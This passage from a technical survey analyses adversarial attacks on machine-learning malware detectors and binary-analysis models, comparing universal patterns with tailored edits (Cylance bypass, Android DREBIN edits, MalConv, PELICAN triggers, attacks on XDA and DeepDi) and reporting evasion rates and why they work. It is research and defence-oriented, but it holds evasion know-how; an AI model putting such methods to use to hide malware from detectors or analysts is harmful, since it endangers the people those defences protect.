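The Skylight tests showed that a universal pattern could work against a deployed detector, on real malware that still ran. Ashkenazy and Zini, who said they weren't AI experts, needed only about a week for the analysis, the bypass and the write-up. However, they had a copy of the product to study, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who can only submit files and see verdicts.

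Skylight tested only Cylance, so the results are also weak evidence about other vendors' products and don't show whether the pattern transfers between models. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that exposure would depend on how much weight a product gave to its machine-learning model. He guessed that Symantec and Trend Micro relied on theirs too little to be at risk, and that Deep Instinct and Endgame might be vulnerable to the same process, though probably not to the same pattern.

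Two studies from 2026 tested altered malware on a wider range of products, although both used tailored attacks. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used several automated tools to alter tens of thousands of files. Of 18,750 files that a standard research model had flagged, 98.4% evaded it after alteration. On VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, most of ten leading products resisted well, but some of the others were highly vulnerable. Vendors may use different settings on VirusTotal than in the products they ship, and the researchers didn't check that the altered files still worked.

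Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, ran 11 antivirus products themselves to test how the products classified files without executing them. A generic attack that adds benign content, the approach closest to Skylight's, evaded the products 9.43% of the time on average, ranging from 1.83% to 35.61%, even though its changes averaged more than three times the size of the original file. Another generic attack reached 20.87%. An attack aimed at the particular bytes behind each product's verdict reached 83.78% with far smaller changes. The generic attacks used feedback from a stand-in model for each product, which may have lowered their rates somewhat.

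These products may mostly look for specific signs of malware, which would explain the gap. In 93% of the samples, fewer than 20 bytes determined the verdict. Benign material can outweigh malicious features in a model that adds up evidence, as it did in Cylance's, but it doesn't remove a matched signature.

Signatures can also cause false alarms. When the researchers inserted short fragments associated with malware into benign programs, nine of the 11 products flagged an average of 81.33% of the programs as malicious. *Breaking the Black Box* doesn't specify whether every program received the same fragment, so it's unclear whether these results amount to a universal pattern.

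## Android and Windows malware detectors

Skylight's tests on Cylance didn't include a tailored attack, so they couldn't show how much less effective an attack becomes when it makes the same addition to every file instead of tailoring it. In a 2021 paper, revised in 2022, Labaca-Castro and colleagues compared fixed and tailored changes in feature space, then searched for fixed edits that worked on real Android and Windows malware.

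### A payload that worked across files

Earlier work had given some evidence that a change made for one file could work in others. Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, attacked MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program. For each malicious file, they calculated and inserted a small block of data that the program never executes. This attack succeeded about 99% of the time. When they inserted blocks made for one file into other files, 75% of the altered files still passed as benign. The malware for these tests came from 223 files in five families, none of which the network had seen in training.

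Each of those blocks was designed for a single file, so a block built for many files might have done better. The reuse probably worked because the MalConv network scans the whole file but keeps only the strongest responses, wherever they occur. An inserted block that provokes stronger responses than the malicious code can therefore displace that code's responses. Kreuk and colleagues plotted this shift for one file and found that every block still worked after they moved it elsewhere in the same file.

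The detector may have been unusually easy to fool because its malicious training files lacked the standard Windows program header, while its benign files came from a working installation. The network could have learned to treat a header as a sign of benign software, and the malware used in the attack had headers.

### Twenty added features

Labaca-Castro and colleagues' fixed and tailored attacks both raised the error rate above 95% by adding 20 features in feature space. The two attacks added mostly the same features, because malware rarely contains the features most typical of benign software.

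Against a linear detector, a fixed pattern is only slightly less effective than a tailored attack even if the program already has some of the features the pattern adds. If a program already has two of the 20 features with the strongest benign weights, a tailored attack adds the 21st and 22nd instead, which gives it an advantage of at most the weight of two features. Such overlaps also tend to be rare, because training gives strongly benign weights to features that are common in ordinary software and uncommon in malware.

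A universal overlay on images had to be far larger than a typical change tailored to one image, whereas 20 features were enough for either kind of attack on malware. However, two error rates above 95% must be within five percentage points of each other, so a limit of fewer than 20 features would be a stricter test of whether tailoring helps.

Yang and colleagues ran the closest recent replication, using newer data and attacking neural networks. They report that tailored changes gave similar results to universal ones, but give figures only for the universal ones. Their attacker found each pattern on a stand-in model, which was either an ordinary classifier or an autoencoder (a network that compresses each program's features into a short list of numbers). With the autoencoder, the attacker looked for a change that moved malware towards the average benign program.

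| Dataset | Limit on the change | Success, classifier stand-in | Success, autoencoder stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows) | 0.25 | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 0.5 | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 50 features | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 100 features | 74.3% | 71.6% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 200 features | 98.3% | 95.0% |

The Windows limits apply to features scaled to run from 0 to 1 in the training data. For Android, the attacker chose 50 or 100 features from the 200 that seemed most informative, but to change 200 features, it chose them from a list of 1,000. The jump in the last row therefore reflects a wider choice of features as well as a larger change. The denominators are all the malware in the victim's own training set, 4,741 Windows programs and 4,542 Android apps. Yang and colleagues report similar results on later malware.

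When malware had to evade both the classifier and CADE, which flags unfamiliar programs for inspection, a larger pattern sometimes lowered the share that succeeded. The bigger changes made programs look benign to the classifier but unlike anything in CADE's training data.

### One edit for almost any Android app

On Android, Labaca-Castro and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear detector that uses yes-or-no facts about an app, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. They adapted a tool by Pierazzi and colleagues that copies pieces of benign apps into malicious ones. The copied code adds benign features but isn't meant to run.

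They searched for edits on one set of malware and measured success on another, so the rates below are for programs that played no part in the search. The best single edit evaded the detector for 98% of the test malware. Chains of five edits picked at random had a median success rate above 90%. (Retraining the detector later cut the attack's success to about 20%.)

The random chains gave the more surprising result. Random noise did far worse than a universal overlay of the same size in the image experiments, but on Android random chains worked almost as well as carefully chosen ones. Searching for the best edit therefore added little, and most of the attack's strength must have come from the supply of benign code. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) warn in *REPLICANT* that, across the field, a strong set of edits can make a mediocre search method look good.

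DREBIN is also fragile, which helps the attacker. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) attacked it in feature space and needed to change only 1.0 features per app on average. A hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly required 6.2. A transplanted piece of code usually brings far more than one feature with it. When they ran a repaired copy of the 2019 tool on DREBIN, it changed 20.7 features per app on average, although its planning had allowed for only 5.0. A single Android edit may therefore change about 20 features, the number that was sufficient in feature space.

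The same tests cast doubt on how many edited apps still work. As released, the 2019 tool built only 4 of 100 apps in the attack on DREBIN, and none of the four ran. After two repairs, every app could be built and started. Scano and colleagues ran 50 of them on a phone and compared the system functions each app called before and after the edit. According to the results table, 32 of the 50 kept their behaviour, but the paper's text gives 38.

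If the same share of apps had kept working in the 2021 experiment, the 98% would fall to between 63% and 74%. This range is a rough guide at best, because Labaca-Castro and colleagues had adapted the tool and because failures from a fixed edit may not be independent. One piece of code might break nearly every app it enters, while another breaks hardly any.

### Windows and the compression step

On Windows, the best chain of edits let 30% of the test malware evade the detector. One common compression step alone achieved 27.2%, so the other edits added less than three percentage points.

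Compression hides much of a program's original content from a detector that doesn't run the file, whereas the benign code added in the Android edits leaves the evidence of malice in place and outweighs it. An attacker can apply the same compression step to every program, but each program compresses to different bytes, so the step is fixed in program space while the change in feature space varies. Some developers also compress legitimate software, so a detector that flagged every compressed file would produce false positives.

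Edits that leave a detector's features mostly unchanged do little to evade it. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), a program automatically rewrote the code of malicious Windows files, but a detector using a standard set of features called EMBER still caught 99.80% of them. The rewriting changed the instructions without changing the files' broad structure much. The detection rate fell to 94.77% only after the researchers also added artificial noise to the features, which isn't an edit to a real file.

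Labaca-Castro and colleagues attributed the gap between the platforms to the available edits, which were fewer on Windows and broke more files. An Android app is a package that can hold unused code, and benign apps provide a large supply of it. McFadden and colleagues had 3,143 usable code fragments for one set of features. A compiled Windows program depends more on where things are in the file, so there are fewer places to make a safe change. Breakage also accumulates with each edit. If each edit left 95% of files working and failures were independent, only 77% of files would still work after five edits.

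Other results support this explanation. In feature space, Yang and colleagues got above 97% on Windows by changing only 17 features, so Windows detectors aren't inherently harder to fool with a fixed change. But they assumed that an attacker could set those features as the pattern required, and they didn't build the files. That assumption could explain much of the gap between their result and the 30%, although the detectors and the attacker's knowledge also differed. Kreuk and colleagues had reached 75% on real Windows files by attacking a detector that reads raw bytes, where almost any inserted data reaches the model. Whether a fixed edit succeeds therefore seems to depend on how freely the attacker can change the detector's input, which the operating system only partly determines.

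### Tailored attacks on Windows

Labaca-Castro and colleagues cited success rates of 24% to 40% for tailored attacks on Windows malware. A fixed chain that reaches 30% falls within that range, but the comparison is rough because the tailored figures come from other experiments. Such experiments can use different malware and detectors, and allow different edits and different numbers of attempts per file. They also differ in whether a file that no longer runs counts as a failure.

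In a fair comparison, both attacks could make the same edits to the same files, and the best tailored attack would do at least as well as the fixed one. The cited range probably reflects the weakness of the tailored attacks of the time and some attackers' limited access more than any strength of the fixed chain.

Later tailored attacks did much better. The attack in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) had a success rate above 95% against three Windows detectors, including MalConv. More than 91% of its altered files met the study's standard for realistic malware, compared with less than 50% for earlier attacks. *PhantomCall* (2026) altered the apparent pattern of calls between a program's functions, and searching separately for each file raised success by about 26 to 62 percentage points. Without that search, fewer than half of the files evaded detectors set to flag 1% of benign programs by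 mistake.

The *PhantomCall* edits were small. On two of its detectors, between 65% and 80% of the files that evaded detection needed a change at only one place in the program. The search helped by finding a good edit for each file.

Neither study tested a universal pattern, so it remains unclear how much less effective one would be on real Windows programs than edits tailored to each program. The difference is probably substantial, because the useful edit to a real file seems to vary from one program to the next, even though both kinds of attack can use the same benign features in feature space.

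### Newer Android detectors

The 98% came from one linear detector. McFadden and colleagues tested seven detectors on Android apps from 2021 to 2024, using code fragments from earlier studies. One attacker added fragments at random, and another used reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning) to decide which fragment to add next and when to submit the app. Both could submit each app up to 20 times, and the detector returned only a label.

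The learned attacker was trained against a substitute detector, which was of the same type as the target but had been trained on different apps. The figures below are averages over three feature sets.

| Detector | Type | Random additions | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Linear | 74.2% | 99.1% |
| SecSVM | Linear, hardened | 54.3% | 98.2% |
| Random forest | Decision trees | 70.7% | 93.3% |
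| DeepDrebin | Neural network | 57.9% | 96.5% |
| RAMDA | Neural network | 82.6% | 99.9% |
| HCC | Neural network | 81.6% | 98.7% |
| DRMD | Neural network, trained by reinforcement learning | 16.8% | 90.2% |

Both attackers varied their additions from app to app, so neither used a universal pattern. The random column still provides a check on the 2021 result. Even with 20 attempts per app, random additions got only 74.2% of malware past the ordinary linear detector, compared with a median above 90% for random chains in 2021. Some of the difference may be because each fragment changed only a few features. The newer test also counted only malware that every detector had caught before the change. In data from 2022, the detectors misclassified 63.8% of malware before any change, so these rates describe the more recognisable minority.

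The age of the detector matters too. Across all combinations of stand-in and target, the learned attacker's success rate averaged 78.7% on malware from one year after the target's training, 89.4% on malware from two years after, and 95.4% on malware from three years after. A study that attacks an old detector with new malware can therefore make an attack look stronger than it is.

### Transfer between linear and neural detectors

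McFadden and colleagues also tested transfer between models by submitting apps that had evaded a stand-in detector, unchanged, to the target detector. When the two detectors were of the same type and used the same features, 59.4% of the apps also evaded the target. The rate fell to 44.7% when the detectors were of different types, such as a linear detector and a neural network, and to 41.3% when the features and training period differed too. DRMD was by far the hardest target to evade in that last condition, with a rate of only 4.2%.

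On Windows, too, files altered to evade one detector can do poorly against another. Nearly all of Košťál and Jureček's altered files evaded the standard research model, but a classifier that the researchers trained themselves missed only 26.1% of the files before the researchers tampered with its training data.

All of these changes were tailored, so they are indirect evidence about universal patterns. A fixed pattern might transfer better between detectors that had learned the same benign features, and it seems plausible that models trained on similar software would do so. Yang and colleagues' patterns transferred well from stand-in models to a victim model the attacker couldn't access, but all the models were neural networks that used the same features.

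An attacker who can query the target can use a learned procedure. Like a universal pattern, it can be reused on many apps after one training run, but it adapts its additions to each app. Across 1,764 combinations of stand-in and target, 78.8% of malware evaded detection with an average of 7.4 queries per app, compared with 43.3% for the apps submitted unchanged. On average, the procedure needed up to three queries to outperform the ready-made apps, so a fixed file can still be the better choice for an attacker who gets only one attempt.

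## Natural triggers in binary analysis models

A malware detector classifies a file as a whole, so an analyst who wants to know what the file does has to take its code apart. Some tools for this use models to recover information lost in compilation, such as the names of functions (the self-contained routines that make up a program). In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported that these models also respond to natural triggers. Their system, PELICAN, found small groups of machine instructions that made a model analyze incorrectly most of the functions it had previously analyzed correctly. Their conference slides give the example of a ransomware function that encrypts every file on a computer. Inserting a trigger makes the model label the function with the name of an ordinary printing routine, and the analyst takes the program for harmless.

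### Five tasks and 15 models

Three of the 15 models help with disassembly, which turns bytes back into instructions, by finding where functions begin or where one function calls another. Three more recover function signatures, meaning the number and types of a function's arguments (the values it receives). Two predict function names, and two predict how heavily the compiler optimised the code. The other five detect whether two functions came from the same source code.

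Nobody had planted a backdoor in any of the 15 models. Five came already trained from their developers, and Zhang and colleagues trained the other ten, nine of them on the developers' own data. Five of the 15 differ from others in the set only in using a newer method of turning instructions into numbers, so the set is less varied than 15 separate designs would be.

To find a trigger, PELICAN needed full access to a model and about 2,000 functions from a standard collection of test programs. A search took 30 minutes on average. The researchers then measured success on the test sets provided by the models' developers, so the rates below are for functions not used in the search.

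### Valid instructions and unchanged behaviour

A trigger for compiled code must consist of instructions that a processor can execute. Zhang and colleagues first tried a search method built for text on StateFormer, one of the signature models. It found a trigger that changed the answer for over 90% of functions, but the trigger was a jumble of instruction fragments that no working program could contain, so this figure overstates what an attacker could achieve. PELICAN considers only complete instructions taken from real programs. When the text method was also restricted to valid instructions, it succeeded on 51% of functions with StateFormer, compared with 78% for PELICAN. Over seven models, the restricted method averaged about 43% and PELICAN about 84%.

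The edit must also preserve the program's behaviour. Most instructions change a register or a memory location, so adding one is likely to break the function. An attacker can avoid this by placing the trigger in code that never runs, but analysts have tools that remove such code. A later section covers how well triggers survive this removal. PELICAN instead makes the trigger part of the function's working code and adjusts the surrounding code so that the result stays the same. Programs with a three-instruction trigger ran about 8% slower on average, whereas hiding the same triggers in code that never runs roughly tripled the running time.

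Zhang and colleagues released only part of PELICAN's code, because the paper's reviewers had raised ethical concerns.

### Success by trigger size and task

The average success rate across the 15 models was 63.87% with one instruction, 86.49% with three, 92.59% with five and 95.00% with seven. (The paper's introduction gives 86.09% for three, but the results for the individual models average 86.49%.) The table gives the average for each task.

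| Task | Models | Score before the attack | One instruction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disassembly | 3 | 99.1–100% | 94.7% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Similarity | 5 | 81.1–91.1% | 69.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Function signatures | 3 | 70.3–96.6% | 53.6% | 83.9% | 91.7% |
| Function names | 2 | 25.3–34.0% | 45.1% | 74.9% | 85.7% |
| Compiler optimisation | 2 | 73.1–73.6% | 37.8% | 73.7% | 84.5% |

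The success rates appear to count only functions that the model got right before the attack, since the drop in each model's score roughly matches its success rate when calculated that way. This matters most for the function-name models, which were often wrong even before the attack. In-nomine, for example, started with a score of 34%, even though the researchers counted a name as correct if just over 5% of its parts were right. A three-instruction trigger succeeded on 68% of the functions in-nomine had named correctly, or about 23% of all functions tested.

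The three disassembly models raise the average, but they are hard to compare with the others. They read raw bytes, so the researchers used bytes as triggers and put them in places that the program never executes. This attack used neither of PELICAN's main techniques, and Zhang and colleagues concede that other attacks might have done equally well. Without these models, the average success rate is about 56% with one instruction, 84% with three and 91% with five.

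Inserting a three-instruction trigger changes more than three instructions, because the surrounding code is also adjusted. The edits averaged 11% of a function's original length, and 35% for StateFormer, whose test functions were short. With five instructions, the figures were 19% and 59%. Edits this large might confuse a model through size alone, but most of the effect came from the choice of instructions. On the six models for which the researchers reported a control, randomly chosen instructions succeeded on 4% to 31% of functions, while PELICAN's best triggers succeeded on 74% to 90%.

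### Comparison with a tailored attack

Zhang and colleagues compared PELICAN with Malware Makeover, a tailored attack from 2021 that uses the model's output to choose each edit to a program. They adapted Malware Makeover to work on single functions and let it change each function as much as PELICAN had. The adapted attack was compatible with only five of the 15 models. The table shows success rates for seven-instruction triggers, the largest size. In the targeted tests, the attacker tried to make the signature models predict "integer" and the naming models predict "init", a common name for set-up routines.

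| Model | Any error, PELICAN | Any error, tailored | Chosen error, PELICAN | Chosen error, tailored | Chosen error, random instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKLAVYA | 96.1% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 39.6% | 22.8% |
| EKLAVYA++ | 93.8% | 75.6% | 94.3% | 59.7% | 45.5% |
| in-nomine | 85.4% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| in-nomine++ | 92.3% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 16.1% | 8.5% |
| StateFormer | 94.9% | 84.4% | 88.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

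The PELICAN paper calls the two attacks comparable at causing any error, which is fair for the naming models. On StateFormer, the tailored attack did better when edits were smaller (84% against PELICAN's 78% at three instructions). But PELICAN did much better on both versions of EKLAVYA, so the tailored attack must have had less useful edits to choose from there or searched them poorly.

The targeted rates are slightly higher than the untargeted ones for three of the models. Every targeted error also counts as an untargeted error, so the two tests must have used different triggers or counted different functions.

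Malware Makeover was good at causing errors because of a flaw in how the models received their input. Its most effective edit moved pieces of a function to another part of the file. The program still ran them in the right order, but the software that prepared the model's input assumed that a function's instructions sit next to each other, so the model never received the moved pieces. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting displaced code back in place before a model reads it. This would address the tailored edit but not PELICAN's triggers, which remain in the function's main body.

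Hiding part of a function can easily make a model give a wrong answer, but the attacker has little control over which one. To get a particular answer, an attacker needs to add something the model associates with it, and Malware Makeover's edits introduce only a few common types of instruction. StateFormer, for example, always predicted that a function's first argument was an integer if the function contained one particular addition instruction. PELICAN could find and insert that instruction, but Malware Makeover was unlikely to produce it.

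Other tailored attacks do reach chosen targets, at least on models that match similar functions. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) reports a 91% success rate on one such model, jTrans, up from 78% for the same attack without guidance from a tool that explains the model's decisions. In *Attacking the First-Principle*, Sauger, Marion and colleagues (2026) disguised functions as other functions of their choice. Without any access to the models, they succeeded 25% to 74% of the time, depending on the set-up. PELICAN's large lead in the targeted tests therefore reflects Malware Makeover's limited edits more than a weakness of tailored attacks in general.

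A fixed trigger may still be less sensitive to the surrounding code than a tailored change. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a single instruction calculated for one function fooled StateFormer when they simply inserted it, but stopped working once they adjusted the surrounding code to preserve the function's behaviour, because the adjustment altered the input for which the instruction was designed. A trigger that works in many functions should be less affected by such adjustments, much as Park and colleagues found that universal image patterns kept some of their effect when shifted. Zhang and colleagues' single example doesn't show how often tailored changes fail in this way.

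Reusing PELICAN's triggers didn't save computing time. With five-instruction triggers, a successful attack took an average of 19.23 seconds per function, compared with 7.68 seconds for Malware Makeover, and PELICAN had also spent 30 minutes finding the trigger. Because PELICAN took longer per function, attacking more functions would only widen the gap. The attacker still has to fit the fixed trigger into each function without breaking the code, so the benefit of reusing it is needing less access to the model.

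### Compiler habits as shortcut features

To find out why the triggers worked, Zhang and colleagues looked for two kinds of bias in the training data. Suppose that a training set contains n functions, of which n_a have the label that the attacker wants (label a). The trigger already occurs naturally in k₁ of the functions with that label and in k₂ of the others. The two measures are:

R1 = n_a / n

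R2 = (k₁ / n_a) / (k₂ / (n − n_a))

R1 is the share of the training set with the attacker's label. A model might favour a label because it is common, and then almost any disturbance could make it predict that label. R2 measures how much more often the trigger occurs in functions with that label than in the rest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 functions take an integer, and the trigger instruction appears in 60 of these (30%) and in 24 of the other 800 (3%). R1 is then 0.2 and R2 is 10. R2 is closely related to the pointwise mutual information that Wallace and colleagues used to explain their trigger words.

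The researchers calculated both measures for six models, covering signatures, names and compiler optimisation, and searched for a trigger for each of several labels. They left out the similarity models, which produce lists of numbers instead of labels. Across labels, the triggers' success varied with R2 and, less closely, with R1, so the link between an instruction and a label seems to have mattered more than how common the label was.

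Success varied greatly by label, as the next table shows. "O0" means the compiler did no optimisation, and "O1" means it did a little.

| Model | Easiest label | Hardest label | Random instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKLAVYA | 84.4% (integer) | 56.0% (floating-point number) | 25.9% |
| EKLAVYA++ | 89.6% (integer) | 57.2% (floating-point number) | 13.7% |
| in-nomine | 82.3% ("init") | 56.4% ("boot") | 28.1% |
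| in-nomine++ | 89.0% ("build") | 63.3% ("check") | 30.6% |
| S2V | 73.7% (O0) | 46.8% (O1) | 8.5% |
| S2V++ | 73.7% (O0) | 47.8% (O1) | 4.3% |

For both versions of EKLAVYA and of S2V, the rate for the easiest label equals the model's overall rate with three instructions. The headline averages therefore seem to apply to an attacker who picks an easy label, and would be lower with other labels.

One of EKLAVYA's triggers shows how such a link arises. On common 64-bit processors, a function receives its third argument in a particular register. Any function it calls may overwrite that register, so if the argument will be needed later, the compiler usually copies it to a register that calls leave intact. Copying a 32-bit integer takes a particular instruction, which is therefore common in functions whose third argument is a 32-bit integer and rare in others. EKLAVYA learned this association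 and predicted an integer whenever the instruction was present, regardless of what the function did with its arguments.

The copy is good evidence in ordinary compiled code because a compiler has little reason to produce it otherwise. But it's a shortcut feature, because it's a by-product of how compilers manage registers and doesn't define the argument's type. An attacker can insert the same copy into a function with no third argument, where it moves a meaningless value.

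Chua, Shen and colleagues (2017) regarded this kind of learning as a strength. *Neural Nets Can Learn Function Type Signatures From Binaries* reported that their model, EKLAVYA, had learned compiler conventions without anyone programming them in, and was about 81% accurate at recovering argument types. Much of the model's usefulness comes from these conventions, so a developer can't simply remove them without losing accuracy on ordinary programs.

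Sometimes a model relies on a single instruction because the function contains little other evidence. In *ReSIL*, Lin, Gao and Lo (2022) trained and tested EKLAVYA on newly compiled programs. Its accuracy at counting a function's arguments fell from 98.7% to 87.7% when the compiler had optimised the code, and to 84.8% in the worst setting. Optimisation can remove the instructions that read or prepare an argument, so the model may be unable to distinguish two functions with different signatures. Given only the function itself, the model identified the type of the first argument 94% to 98% of the time, but the type of the third only 83% to 92%. *ReSIL* improved accuracy by recovering some of the missing evidence from neighbouring functions. Such evidence might also make a model less dependent on a single instruction, but the paper didn't test that against triggers.

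Zhang and colleagues also hid triggers in code that never runs, and the results further support the shortcut explanation. Across the 12 models that take instructions as input, these triggers succeeded about 78% of the time, compared with 84% for triggers in working code. An instruction that never executes can't change what a function does, so the models must have responded to its presence alone. The position of the triggers also mattered. The hidden ones always came at the start of a function, where compiled code normally handles its arguments, and they outperformed PELICAN's own triggers on all three signature models. On S2V++, which predicts the optimisation level, they succeeded only 31% of the time.

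In their slides, Zhang and colleagues attribute the triggers mainly to bias that compilers introduce. The evidence for this is strong but mostly correlational. They tested a modest number of labels on six related models and judged by eye how well the rates followed R1 and R2. A more direct test would balance the training data so that the copying instruction is equally common with and without an integer argument, retrain the model, and check whether the trigger stops working. If it did, the compiler bias would clearly be the cause.

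Similar triggers seem to be common in normally trained models, judging by the findings of Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several of PELICAN's developers. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for natural triggers in source code.

### Transfer to commercial tools

If the bias comes from compilers, models trained by different people should share it, because most software is built with the same few compilers. A trigger found on one model might then work on another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on DeepDi, a closed-source commercial disassembler. They took a short byte trigger they had found on XDA, one of the research models, and added it to unused space next to each function in a set of test programs.

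DeepDi's average F1 score for finding functions fell from 91.64% to 16.67%. The F1 score combines the share of reported functions that are real with the share of real functions that the tool finds. It fell most in unoptimised code, from 99% to 2% for 32-bit programs and from 91% to 1% for 64-bit ones. Even in the least affected setting, it fell to 30%.

DeepDi represents a program as a graph of relations between instructions, whereas XDA reads a sequence of bytes. The trigger resembled code that compilers commonly produce for conditional statements, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that both tools had learned to rely on such patterns.

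The drop is large enough to leave little doubt that the trigger worked on DeepDi, but the reason is less certain. DeepDi locates functions with hand-written heuristics as well as its neural network, so learned bias may not explain the whole drop. The published comparison is with untouched programs, not with programs given other bytes in the same places, so any unexpected bytes there might have caused some of the drop.

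The researchers reported the problem before publication, and DeepDi's developers acknowledged it and began working on improvements. The other commercial target was BinaryAI, a service that recognises copied code in compiled programs. Its operators replied that the problem didn't affect the new architecture they had recently introduced. The main paper gives no success rate for BinaryAI, so it's hard to judge how serious the original weakness was.

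By 2024, BinaryAI was matching compiled code to source code to find open-source libraries inside a product, according to *Binary Software Composition Analysis via Intelligent Binary Source Code Matching* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2024). It isn't clear whether this was the new architecture the vendor mentioned in its reply. Matching against source code could weaken triggers that exploit similarities between compiled functions, but the attacker would still control one side of the comparison.

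### Single functions and older models

PELICAN's success rates are for individual functions, each with its own copy of the trigger. To mislead an analyst about a whole program, an attacker would have to edit every function that reveals what the program does, and hope that nothing else reveals it. If a program had five such functions, and each edit succeeded 86% of the time independently of the others, the model would be fooled on all five only 47% of the time. An analyst who notices one of these functions may well examine the rest more closely.

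In a separate test of whether edited programs still worked, Zhang and colleagues inserted triggers for 12 models into benchmark programs and common utilities that come with extensive test cases. Every program edited with access to its source code produced the expected output, as did 93.3% of those edited from compiled files alone. The rest crashed or gave wrong results because of errors in recovering the instructions. Malware authors normally have their own source code, so the lower figure applies mainly to people who want to disguise someone else's program.

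These checks used different material from the main success tests, in which the developers' test sets often consisted of isolated functions that couldn't run on their own. For the models that take instructions as input, the main results therefore don't show how often an edited program both worked and caused the model to make an error. The DeepDi test used complete programs, but its trigger never ran.

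The models are also old, dating from 2015 to 2021. Newer tools attempt more of an analyst's job. *Idioms* (2025) uses language models to turn compiled code back into readable source code, predicting the definitions of complex data types along with the code that uses them. A model that has to produce a consistent function might be harder to mislead with one instruction than a model that only picks a type from a short list, but PELICAN's results don't show whether it is.

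Newer function-matching models still seem to depend on surface patterns. *EXHIB* (2026) found performance gaps of up to 30% when it tested leading models on firmware and on functions that do the same thing but were written differently. Sauger and colleagues tested eight models, several more recent than those in PELICAN. Changing only a function's branches and loops had a limited effect on most models, but inserting harmless instructions without altering that structure stopped six of the eight from recognising the original function in more than 43% of attempts. Those insertions were tailored to each function and to what it was meant to be mistaken for, so a single fixed trigger might do considerably worse on the same models.

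## Ordinary compiler output and fixed rewrites as tests of binary models

PELICAN's search for triggers needed full access to each model. But if triggers resemble patterns that compilers produce, some should already occur in ordinary software, and an attacker might find them by noting where a model makes mistakes. Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, tested this idea on XDA and DeepDi, two models that find where functions begin.

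### Function boundaries in ordinary compiled code

The researchers compiled 53 open-source packages with 13 versions of two common compilers, GCC and Clang, and recorded where each function began. Some compiler settings add security checks at the start or end of functions, and these models use the code there as evidence. For comparison, the researchers also ran IDA Pro, a standard commercial disassembler that uses fixed rules. The table gives average F1 scores per program.

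| How the programs were built | IDA Pro | XDA | DeepDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 90.8% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| Optimised for small size | 85.1% | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| Obfuscated | 90.9% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| With control-flow protection | 88.0% | 92.3% | 91.9% |

The unusual settings had a limited effect on the models' scores. XDA scored 5.3 points lower on builds with control-flow protection than on ordinary builds, and DeepDi scored 3.3 points lower. IDA Pro also lost 2.8 points, so these programs were probably harder for any method. Both models still outscored IDA Pro on all four sets in the table. The paper calls XDA's losses significant, which is a strong word for average drops of this size.

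Results were much worse on some individual programs. In one, a single instruction that the compiler used repeatedly was in effect a natural trigger, causing DeepDi to report more than 3,000 functions that didn't exist. That instruction often makes room for variables at the start of a function, but here the compiler had used it to prepare calls with many arguments.

Other compiler settings can also mislead models. *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues, 2025) studied inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of that function's code. On six models that judge whether two functions match, normal inlining lowered F1 scores by 3.6% and recall, the share of true matches that a model recognises, by 6.2% on average. Settings that forced far more inlining did more damage. However, one model that predicts function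 names did slightly better on inlined code.

### One sequence in every program

Bundt and colleagues then turned these accidental errors into an attack. They ranked each model's mistakes by frequency to get candidate sequences, and found that an unguided search over short byte sequences also worked. They rebuilt the ordinary programs with a little filler after each function, then replaced the filler with a candidate that the program would never execute. They used the same sequence in every program, which made it a universal pattern. They needed only to run each model and observe its output.

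DeepDi and XDA both kept high F1 scores with filler alone. The chosen sequences reduced DeepDi's median score to well below 25% at all three optimisation settings tested. XDA's also fell sharply, though less on unoptimised code, while IDA Pro was almost unaffected. In the most extreme case, DeepDi found only four of the 6,679 functions in a mathematics library.

The filler test provides part of the control that PELICAN's test on DeepDi lacked, because it shows that extra material next to a function isn't harmful in itself.

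A pattern therefore doesn't need the kind of optimisation PELICAN used. But someone still has to pick a good sequence, and picking the best of many candidates is a crude form of optimisation. Ordinary compiler output provided useful starting points but did not cause losses on this scale by itself.

### Syntax or short context?

Bundt and colleagues attribute the errors to a reliance on syntax, the form of the code rather than what it does. XDA, which was adapted from a language model, first learns to predict hidden bytes from the bytes around them, and then to label function boundaries. Neither task requires it to work out what the instructions do. The same function can also take very different forms. In the paper's example, a small addition function takes more than a dozen instructions without optimisation and only two with it.

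Developers can train on more forms of each program, but one version of Clang lists 1,013 options, so no training set could cover every combination. *XDA* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, tested it at several optimisation levels and on five kinds of obfuscated programs. Those tests are weaker evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who chooses sequences based on its mistakes.

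The syntax explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. DeepDi's graph of instructions gives it some information about what the code does, yet the attack still made it miss most functions. A more specific explanation may be that DeepDi classifies an instruction as a function start using only that instruction, the three before it and the three after it. A short sequence next to a function can fill much of that window. *Disa* (2025) also attributes some of DeepDi's errors on obfuscated programs to the short context.

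IDA Pro's results also fit this narrower explanation. The tool doesn't analyze what a program is for either, but it follows calls and jumps from one piece of code to another, so bytes that no instruction leads to affect it less.

### Fixed rewrites and function matching

Other models match functions, which helps analysts recognise known library routines or vulnerabilities. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim et al., 2026) tested six of these models on 9,565 altered versions of 620 programs, made with eight kinds of behaviour-preserving rewrites.

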